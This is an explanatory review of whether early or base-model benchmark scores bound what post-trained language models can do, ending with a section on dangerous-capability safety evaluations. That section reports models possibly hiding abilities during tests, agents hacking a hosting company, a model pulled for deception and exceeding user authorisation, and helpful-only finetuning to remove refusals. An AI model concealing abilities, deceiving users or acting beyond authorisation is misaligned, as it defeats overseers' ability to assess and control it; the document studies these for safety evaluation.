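| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning for both models. For the mathematics model, lowering the temperature alone recovered two thirds of the gain. Power sampling draws only on the base model, so that share of the gain cannot have required solutions the base model could not produce. With several attempts per problem, power sampling beat the trained model, and with many attempts its score converged with the base model's.

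The comparison is less informative outside mathematics, because the GRPO models had trained only on MATH. The most striking result, a 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, which had already been instruction-tuned. GRPO lowered that model's score from 21.3 to 13.4, so the lead partly reflects training that went badly. For early testing, though, the method has a practical advantage over pass@k because it scores a single final answer, which is what users of the finished model will see.

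### Coverage

How well heavy sampling works depends on how often the base model gives a good answer a reasonable probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a definition. Let π be a source of good answers and π̂ the model. For N attempts,

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

when a prompt x comes up and the source gives the answer y. Cov_N is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a low value is good. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that if someone draws on the order of N answers and keeps the best, the remaining shortfall compared with the source is roughly Cov_N.

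The pretraining loss can fail to reflect this because, up to a constant, it is the mean of log(π/π̂), whereas coverage depends on the extreme cases. Suppose model A makes every good answer 8 times too rare. Model B gives 90% of good answers the right probability and makes the other 10% about 22,000 times too rare. The mean logarithm is 2.1 for A and 1.0 for B, so B has the lower loss. With N = 16, however, Cov_N is zero for A and 10% for B. With a few dozen attempts per prompt, a tester would find good answers to every prompt using A, but to only 90% of them using B.

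Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models on a graph puzzle and found that the gap between the model's predictions and the data kept shrinking during training, while coverage eventually began to worsen. When they allowed many attempts, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did. They also showed that the loss becomes less informative for long answers because it adds up small errors over all the tokens and so grows with length, while coverage in their puzzle did not.

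Coverage is harder to measure than loss because π is unknown for real training text. The proof is about picking the best of N answers. For reinforcement learning, Chen, Huang and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

The way GRPO works makes that plausible. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and if all of them fail, they provide no training signal. At a success rate of 0.01, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one success, but at 0.0001, fewer than one in a thousand do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher to help with a few problems just beyond the model's reach until some attempts succeed, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone, but the teacher contributed something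 from outside the base model, much as in distillation.

### Longer training

According to Wen and colleagues, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had trained in a single domain such as mathematics and stopped before the model could really explore. *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Its released model is one of the two small ones for which Yang confirmed a crossing, so prolonged training did not prevent the loss on competition mathematics. Yang's test can't show whether the model gained new abilities on other kinds of task.

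Results from longer or larger training are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported higher pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting gap on recent programming problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning but had a much larger effect on format. It also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, these problems were never far beyond the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time with one sample.

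The training a model gets before reinforcement learning may matter as much as how long the reinforcement learning lasts. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied different kinds of post-training to its checkpoints. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a base checkpoint, but after finetuning on solutions it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Direct reinforcement learning on a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%.

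Bansal and colleagues describe this as expanding what the model can do, and attribute the narrowing that others saw to supervised finetuning. Yang's controlled runs are a reason for caution. Yang also applied GRPO directly to a base model, and the trained model fell behind the original only at around 200 attempts, far more than the 32 that Bansal and colleagues tried. The gains were also weaker on the harder MATH problems. On those problems, reinforcement learning worked much better after 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text were added to pretraining, but a model four times as large gained no more from it than the small one.

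### Tasks with many steps

An agent that searches for information or edits files gets feedback after each step, and its next step often depends on that feedback. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning adds abilities in such tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, allowing up to five searches per attempt, and gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each kind.

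| Solved at least once, of 100 | Starting model | After imitation of expert solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five dependent-search questions that the starting model had not, and lost one that it had. If training had no effect and questions changed sides at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, the agent gained three questions and lost three, which gives a sense of how much results vary by chance. The starting model could also fail a question 64 times and still have a 4% success rate on it. Zhai and colleagues' claim that training "genuinely enlarges" the agent's abilities is therefore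 stronger than these results support. There is firmer evidence that reinforcement learning and imitation have different effects. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search questions that the imitation-trained model did not, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved, although both were trained on the same 200 problems.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for agents that search collections of documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the best of two attempts beat the best of sixteen from the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. The developers take this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what it already knew, but it might equally reflect a large gain in reliability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 60%, at least one of two attempts succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 81% for sixteen attempts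 before training. Telling the two explanations apart would take far more than sixteen attempts.

The case for a ceiling is therefore strongest for mathematics problems answered in a single reply by models of up to 32 billion parameters. In these cases, a few hundred samples from the base model usually include correct answers to most of the problems the trained model can solve, except perhaps on the hardest competition problems when the reasoning must also be sound. The question is still open for agents. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached", while experiments by Zhai and colleagues and by the developers of KARL suggest, but do not prove, that training can exceed those limits.

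For long tasks, the distinction between new and existing abilities may matter less than it seems. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a base model gets each one right a quarter of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, it succeeds about once in nine. The base model could already do every step, but sampling whole attempts from it would almost never show the task solved.

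## The argument that an early score is a lower bound

The argument that a base model's score is a lower bound holds for some things the score might bound and fails for others, and people who make the argument often don't say which they mean. They reason that if a base model solved 60% of a set of problems, the finished model must be able to solve at least 60%, since training builds on what is already there. This would make a high score easier to interpret than a low one, because training may bring out much more than a low score shows.

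### Four premises and three targets

The argument can draw on four premises:

1. Clean score: neither luck nor leaked test questions inflated the early score.
2. Retention: post-training kept what the base model could do.
3. Elicitation: the later test brings out at least as large a share of the model's ability as the early test did.
4. Access: somebody still has the base weights and can run them.

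The early score might be a lower bound on the released model's score, on the best result anyone can get from the base weights with the right prompts and sampling, or on the best result after someone trains those weights further.

For the released model, write each score as

score = q · C

where C is the model's capability and q is the share of it that the test brings out. If post-training doesn't lower C and the later test doesn't lower q, the later score cannot be lower than the early one. Suppose the base model has C = 80 and the early test brings out nine tenths of it, for a score of 72. If post-training raises C to 85 but the later test brings out only seven tenths, the released model scores 59.5. If post-training lowers C to 70 and the later test is as good as the early one, the released model scores 63. Either failure breaks the bound, and the later score alone doesn't reveal which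 one occurred.

The other two bounds do not depend on facts about post-training. Capability is the highest score that any procedure can reach with a given effort. The early test is one of those procedures, so capability cannot be lower than the early score. The same holds if further training is allowed, because anyone whose training makes a copy worse can go back to the original. Both bounds require that the original weights still exist, although deleting them would not change the released model's score.

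| What the early score might bound | Clean score | Retention | Elicitation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The released model's score | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
| The best result from the base weights | needed | not needed | not needed | needed |
| The best result after further training | needed | not needed | not needed | needed |

"Needed" here means that the argument relies on the premise. The bound can still hold when a premise is false. Suppose the base model's capability C is 80 and an early test brings out only half of it, giving a score of 40. If post-training lowers C to 70 and a later test brings out nine tenths of it, the finished model still scores 63. Finished models may often beat their early scores because better elicitation outweighs some real loss.

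### Luck and leaked questions

Luck inflates a score most obviously when the model can guess, as on a multiple-choice test, but it also does so when a tester tries many prompts and keeps the best result. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of 20 prompts, and that a tester runs each prompt on 100 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. The same prompt would probably score about 50% on new questions, so the 59% is not a valid lower bound. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

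Test questions that leak into the training data also inflate a score. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI searched the training data for exam questions, scored each exam with and without the ones it found, and reported the lower score. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of reasoning tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left out the BIG-bench results. Such checks may miss questions that have been reworded.

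A score on leaked questions is still a lower bound on how well the model can do on those questions, since the same weights will answer them correctly again, but not on how well it can do on new questions of the same kind, which is nearly always what people want to know.

### What post-training loses

The premise that finetuning preserves what a model can already do was doubtful from the start. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) finetuned Google models of five sizes on about 40 tasks written as instructions, then tested them on kinds of task they had left out. Finetuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. Even the largest model, when finetuned on a fuller mixture, beat its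 base version on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. Most of these tasks ask the model to finish a sentence, which is so similar to pretraining that an instruction adds little.

Instruction finetuning doesn't always hurt small models. In the later Google comparison of encoder-decoders and causal decoders, it helped even a decoder with 150 million parameters, although the tests in that comparison may have been closer to the finetuning tasks. *CLASS-IT* (2025) found no consistent zero-shot gain from instruction finetuning in still smaller models trained on about as much language as a child hears.

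Preference training also lowered some scores. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported drops relative to GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag and on translation from French to English. It called such losses an "alignment tax" because they were a side effect of training the model to follow people's wishes.

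A year later, GPT-4 showed no sign of the tax in its average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. But its score on the writing section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, fell from 90.9% to 84.1%, and its mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. These percentages match 40 and then 37 right answers out of 44 in writing, and 53 and then 50 out of 58 in mathematics, so each drop would be three questions. That is too few to establish a loss, but it does show that the average can hold steady while scores on particular exams fall.

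#### Losses hidden in a steady average

A model's average score can stay level while it loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, and as gained if the reverse happened. They covered almost 30 pairs of models, using benchmarks divided into about a hundred parts.

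Some of these changes are only guesses that came out differently. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost in this way as

(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − a′)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. The first factor is the share of questions that the model had guessed correctly, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer afterwards. They subtract the result from the raw count, and do the same for gains.

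The table shows their results for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. All figures are percentages corrected for guessing.

| Category | Correct before | Correct after | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 79.1 | 46.2 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 60.8 | 52.9 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Science and technology | 45.5 | 57.8 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 30.5 | 46.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
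| Mathematics, written answers | 3.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| All categories | 54.5 | 55.1 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

(The last two columns don't account exactly for the change between the first two, because the correction for guessing stretches the differences in accuracy.)

Overall accuracy rose by less than a point, though about one question in nine changed from wrong to right and a similar share changed from right to wrong. The early average was a valid lower bound on the later one, but the score for culture fell by 33 points, so the early score for that category was not a lower bound. The category is narrow, however, with only two BigBench Hard tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

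The correction for guessing probably removes too little. A model that reliably answers 73.3% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random will have an accuracy of 80%. If it takes the test again with no training in between, 5% of its answers will go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, because it treats a question that the model had guessed as no harder than the average question the second time. The remaining 3.7 points would look like forgetting even though the model had not changed. Harmon and colleagues found the same trends with a stricter count based on answers that agreed across repeated runs, so the large losses are credible, but losses of a few points are less so.

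How much a model forgets depends a lot on its training. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters forgot between 6.7% and 8.5% of questions during instruction tuning, and the largest model forgot the least. Two versions of LIMO, finetuned on a small set of worked-out reasoning, forgot about 3% relative to the instruction-tuned model they started from. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics, forgot 28.8% of questions, and its corrected accuracy fell from 54.5% to 21.1%. Overtraining can increase forgetting.

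Harmon and colleagues found that supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting. In Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, however, supervised finetuning on solutions lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. The second comparison is better controlled, because both kinds of training started from the same checkpoints, but it covers only one small model.

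#### Abilities that finetuning works against

Some losses, such as the loss of calibration, are predictable because the finished model's job conflicts with what the test measures. In a well-calibrated model, for instance, about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI found that base GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU and that post-training reduced this considerably. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the loss as a general effect that occurs even when accuracy improves, though it relies on OpenAI's work for this. The paper suggests that part of the cause is scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

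Post-training can also make models worse at sampling. A model repeatedly asked to pick one of five options with stated probabilities should match those probabilities over many requests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 higher for instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models than for their base models. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage of post-training, whereas continued pretraining of a Qwen model on code caused no such increase. The base models were also poor at the task, so even a low early score was not a lower bound on how the finished models performed.

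Similar losses appear when researchers use models to imitate people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that for Qwen models the gap has grown with each generation. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that base models also matched human survey answers better, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

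Post-trained models have a strong advantage on other tasks. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, the only two base models ranked last of 17, mainly because their answers rarely contained the required analysis. They also had different prompts and output limits from the other models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. All its instruction-tuned models did at least as well overall as their base versions, although some DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models did worse on particular tasks. Post-training thus often preserves or improves the overall score, but its effect on a particular ability is uncertain without testing.

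### Later tests that bring out less

The largest reported drops may come from the later test. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 grade-school math problems that each version solved at least once in 20 attempts when reasoning step by step.

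| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base version outscored the instruction-tuned version for seven of the eight models tested, and Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points lower after instruction tuning. With eight worked examples, Llama3-70B's drop shrank to 3.86 points, and the base version scored higher for four models and the tuned version for the other four.

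In Munjal and colleagues' results, the tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 85% of the problems without examples, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion, solved 68%. It isn't credible that Kimi-K2 is worse at grade-school arithmetic. Something in the test must have suppressed the large models' scores, and adding eight examples largely corrected it. This explanation seems simpler than Munjal and colleagues' conclusion that tuned models rely on prompt patterns more than on reasoning.

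Munjal and colleagues also tested the two versions differently. For the base models, they used CoT decoding, which starts each of the 20 attempts with a different one of the 20 likeliest first tokens and then always continues with the most probable token. A small language model extracted the answer from whatever the base model wrote. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, and they generated their 20 attempts at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the attempts are nearly identical. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at the normal temperature of 1, the less likely one comes up only about once in 3,300 tries at 0.05. The base models therefore had 20 varied attempts, while the tuned models effectively had little more than one. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

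The choice of grading software can change whether a model's base or tuned version scores higher. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points above the tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points above it with another. For Kimi-K2, switching between the two graders changed which version scored higher.

Worked examples did not close the gap everywhere. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base version still scored higher for seven of eight models after one example, by as much as 19 points for Llama3-70B. Luck may explain part of this. With 20 varied attempts and no examples, the smallest Qwen base model solved 93% of the problems in the diagnosis category, probably because many answers there are small whole numbers that are easy to guess. Some published rows also seem to be copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six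 of seven categories, and the smallest Qwen base model's scores with one example match those of a much larger Qwen base model without any.

These results are good counterexamples to the claim that a released model will score at least as high as its base model did, because someone who ran the tuned Llama3-70B under these conditions would get 58%. The results are weak evidence that instruction tuning destroyed any ability to do mathematics, because the elicitation premise failed so badly that the comparison cannot test the retention premise.

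Harmon and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Models specialised in programming appeared to forget a great deal when given a chat prompt without examples, but adding worked examples removed much of the apparent loss. One cause was that a model could answer an ordinary factual question and then add program code, which prevented the marking software from detecting the answer. They accept that their main results may also partly reflect failures of elicitation, since they gave worked examples to base models but not to tuned models.

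Giving both versions the same prompt doesn't settle the matter either. Spangher and colleagues used a shared prompt without chat formatting, because base models cannot use such formatting, and at 32 billion parameters the post-trained model did worse than its base model. Post-training may have reduced the model's ability, or the model may have done worse because it was trained for chat and the prompt lacked chat formatting. Telling these apart would require trying several prompts on each version and comparing the best results.

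### Who still has the base weights

The two bounds that don't depend on post-training depend instead on access to the base model. Once a developer publishes a base model, anyone can keep a copy, so an early score remains a bound however badly later training goes. Munjal and colleagues tested only open models because they needed the base versions. But developers sometimes publish a finished model without its base. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* notes that Qwen's latest generations lack base models in the larger sizes. In its tests, an older base model with 72 billion parameters matched human behaviour best.

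Anyone who states such a bound should therefore say whom it applies to. If a company keeps its base weights private, an early score is a lower bound on what the company can do with them, but not on what customers can do if they can only send requests to the finished model. Someone who has only the finished weights might recover a lost ability by finetuning them, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

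### Stating a bound with a confidence limit

A valid bound needs an allowance for chance, which a confidence limit provides. Suppose a model solves s of n questions that are a random sample of some larger set. The lower 95% limit L is the success rate at which s or more successes would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = s to n

If the true rate were below L, a result this good would be even rarer. Testers who use this rule will set L too high at most one time in twenty.

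For example, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 1,198 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K (90.82%) without worked examples, which gives L = 89.4%. So, with 95% confidence, the base model can solve at least 89.4% of problems like those in GSM8K, given 20 attempts by CoT decoding and someone who can recognise a correct answer.

The limit L accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test, so leaked questions need a separate check. Suppose a search found 100 of the problems in the training data and the model had solved all 100. Removing them leaves 1,098 correct answers out of 1,219, and L falls to about 88.5%. If other leaks went undetected, the true figure could be even lower, and no formula based on the score alone can correct for that.

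In this example, whether 89.4% is a lower bound also depends on what is being estimated. The base weights are public, so anyone who can run them can get at least 89.4%. The released, tuned version scored 58.2% in the test without examples, so 89.4% is not a lower bound on its score, even though both figures come from the same paper and the same problems.

### What a lower bound leaves open

Lower bounds don't show which of two models is better. By the same calculation, the base version of Qwen3-8B, which solved 97.65% of the GSM8K problems without examples, has a lower bound of 96.8%, compared with 89.4% for Llama3-70B. With eight worked examples, however, the Llama model scored 95.4% and the Qwen model 93.0%. These scores are consistent with both bounds, because a bound applies to the best result obtainable from the weights, and the Qwen model can still do as well as before without examples.

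To prove that the Qwen model is more capable, one would have to show that no allowed procedure could bring the Llama model above 96.8%. Ordinary test scores cannot establish such an upper bound, no matter how many are collected. Because early scores don't limit how much a model can improve, one model can overtake another after finetuning while both early scores remain valid lower bounds.

A lower bound also cannot establish that an ability is absent. If a model solves none of 1,319 problems, the lower bound on its success rate is zero, which is uninformative because it holds for every model. The result does support an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate under the same procedure, because a higher true rate would have produced at least one success in 95% of such tests. But the model may score far higher under another procedure, as a Qwen mathematics model did when Liu and colleagues removed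 the template under which it had solved almost nothing.

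## Safety evaluations run before post-training is finished

Deciding whether a model is safe to train further or release requires an estimate of the most that anyone could get it to do. An early score is at best a lower bound on that, so a high score is much stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can solve half of a set of cyberattack tasks. If a partly trained version solves 60% of them, the developer already knows enough to act, but if it solves only 10%, the finished model might still solve 60%.

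### Why developers test early

Testing only finished models would avoid this problem, but a model can do harm before release because it runs code and uses tools during training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

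Safeguards also take time to build. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the level above "High" in its policy on dangerous capabilities. It extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI could justify these precautions without knowing how capable the finished model would be.

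### From a low score to an upper estimate

A developer can still clear a model on early evidence by leaving a safety margin between the score and the threshold. The margin has to cover everything that could raise the score later:

upper estimate = early score + sampling error + gain from remaining post-training + gain from later elicitation

The last term includes better prompts and tools that users may invent after release, and finetuning by anyone who obtains the weights. The developer can clear the model only if the upper estimate is below the threshold.

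METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured the last two terms for GPT-4 (METR, 2024). It connected different versions of the model to a simple agent program and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering hard science questions with web access. The base model solved 5% of the tasks, even with a worked demonstration in its prompt. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% with the same program, which METR reports as a gain of 26 percentage points. METR's best agent gained about as much from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Adding better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step raised the score to 38%, but this further gain of eight points was not statistically significant.

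For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and a base model solves 20 of 200 dangerous tasks, or 10%. Its upper 95% confidence limit is about 14%. Adding METR's gains of 26 and 8 points gives 48%, just below the threshold, so the model passes.

But a gain could also carry over to another model by multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than by adding percentage points. In METR's experiment, the rise from 5% to 38% multiplied the odds by about 11.6. Multiplying the odds at the upper limit of 14% by the same factor gives 65%, well over the threshold. Data from one model on one set of tasks can't show which method is right.

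If the developer tests after post-training instead, the choice of method matters much less. For example, the model might then solve 60 of the 200 tasks (30%), with an upper limit of about 36%.

| Version tested | Score | Upper 95% limit | Upper estimate, adding points | Upper estimate, multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 14% | 48% | 65% |
| After post-training | 30% | 36% | 44% | 45% |

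The model passes the later test by either method, as long as further elicitation adds fewer than 14 points. A cautious developer would allow for more than the 8 points METR added, because METR could finetune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left many obvious techniques untried. The 26-point figure may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and chose tasks likely to show differences between its agents.

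A developer can also build the margin into the threshold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and acting before a model reaches a concerning level. It cites Anthropic's policy at the time, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. For a model that barely passed a task to succeed on half its attempts, its odds of success would have to rise ninefold.

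That may be less generous than it sounds, because METR's two gains together multiplied the odds of success by more than nine. The comparison is rough because METR's figures average over easy and hard tasks. A rule of this kind also requires many attempts at each task. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and a tester would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

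### Gains expressed as training compute

The size of the margin depends on how much post-training can add, which is hard to compare across tests with different scales. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into compute. They take the score that a model trained with compute C reaches with some improvement, such as a new tool, and estimate the compute C′ that the same kind of model would have needed to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is then

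C′ / C

For example, one project improved a program for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems by training it to check every step rather than only the final answer. This added 8 points. In the same project, a model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points correspond to

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

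so the improvement was worth about eight times the training compute.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Including worked examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine had a gain of more than 20 on several kinds of question. Finetuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. People who could never afford to pretrain such a model might therefore be able to improve one considerably, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover them.

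A developer that knows how scores rise with compute can convert a compute-equivalent gain into a safety margin in points. If tenfold compute adds 10 points on a dangerous task, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 corresponds to a margin of 7 points, and a gain of 20 corresponds to 13. In a related method from METR's template safety policy, the developer fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take its models over a threshold. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* likewise recommends running important tests on smaller models and extrapolating.

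The estimates are too rough to serve as safety margins on their own. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often compared published scores for only two models. A high estimate may also reflect a test on which extra compute barely helps, rather than a powerful technique. For finetuning on mathematical text combined with majority voting, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, and they call some of these results implausible. They also expect diminishing returns, so multiplying the gains from several techniques would probably overstate the total.

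The gain from post-training also varies greatly between tasks. Training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences improved its instruction following, as judged by people, by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not improve its results on many standard language tests. A safety margin based on ordinary benchmarks may therefore be far too small, or larger than necessary, for a dangerous task.

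### Which version to test

A developer that wants a smaller margin can test a version closer to the most capable one. People disagree about which version that is.

Some people want developers to test base models as well as finished ones. They worry that post-training may teach a model not to display abilities it still has, and testing the base model might reveal those abilities. For example, a chess program trained with rewards for making its opponent work hard and penalties for winning would lose every game, and its results would not show how well it could play.

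Critics reply that post-training improves models at programming and agent work, because developers train for these skills. Base models usually do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompting, so a low score is little evidence that the finished model will also do badly. The critics accept that finished models may refuse to help with weapons or cybercrime, so they propose testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions well but not to refuse.

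METR's results for GPT-4 support the critics on agent tasks. The best reason to test base models is that post-training works against some abilities, such as imitating human behaviour. Few of these abilities look dangerous in themselves, though convincing imitation could plausibly help with fraud. Testing base models is therefore a sensible addition to testing a helpful-only version, but a poor substitute for it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside testers at least a helpful-only model, and ideally the means to finetune it and train it with reinforcement learning.

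In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) partly avoids the dispute by recommending that testers at least finetune the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. It also recommends that testers with several versions use whichever scores highest. Picking the highest score inflates the result through luck, but overestimating a model is the safer error in a test meant to clear it.

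METR also tells testers to sort the remaining failures into three groups. Some are "spurious", such as refusals, formatting errors or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a little training or programming would fix them. Others are real limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. The rest are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of time. Testers can fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success.

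Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 20, fails 25 for spurious reasons and fails 55 for real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises its score from 20% to 45%. That is probably too high, since some of those 25 attempts would have failed later for another reason. If they had succeeded as often as the other 75, the score would have been about 27%. The 45% figure is safer to use when deciding whether to clear a model.

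At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the safety margin is large enough. METR suggests that another team then try to beat the result, as a check. It calls the guidelines reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. A model might also hide an ability during a test, so METR suggests trying the procedure on a model deliberately built to hide abilities.

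A developer may also make several finished models from one base model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model further reinforcement learning and build later models from it. Each of those models would need its own tests, because a later version could do more than tests of an earlier one showed.

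### Finetuning for the worst case

The most direct way to estimate what later training could add is to do that training. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly final checkpoint of the larger, 120-billion-parameter version and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

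OpenAI first made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on specialised questions, with access to a web browser. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, OpenAI used another of its models, o3, to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

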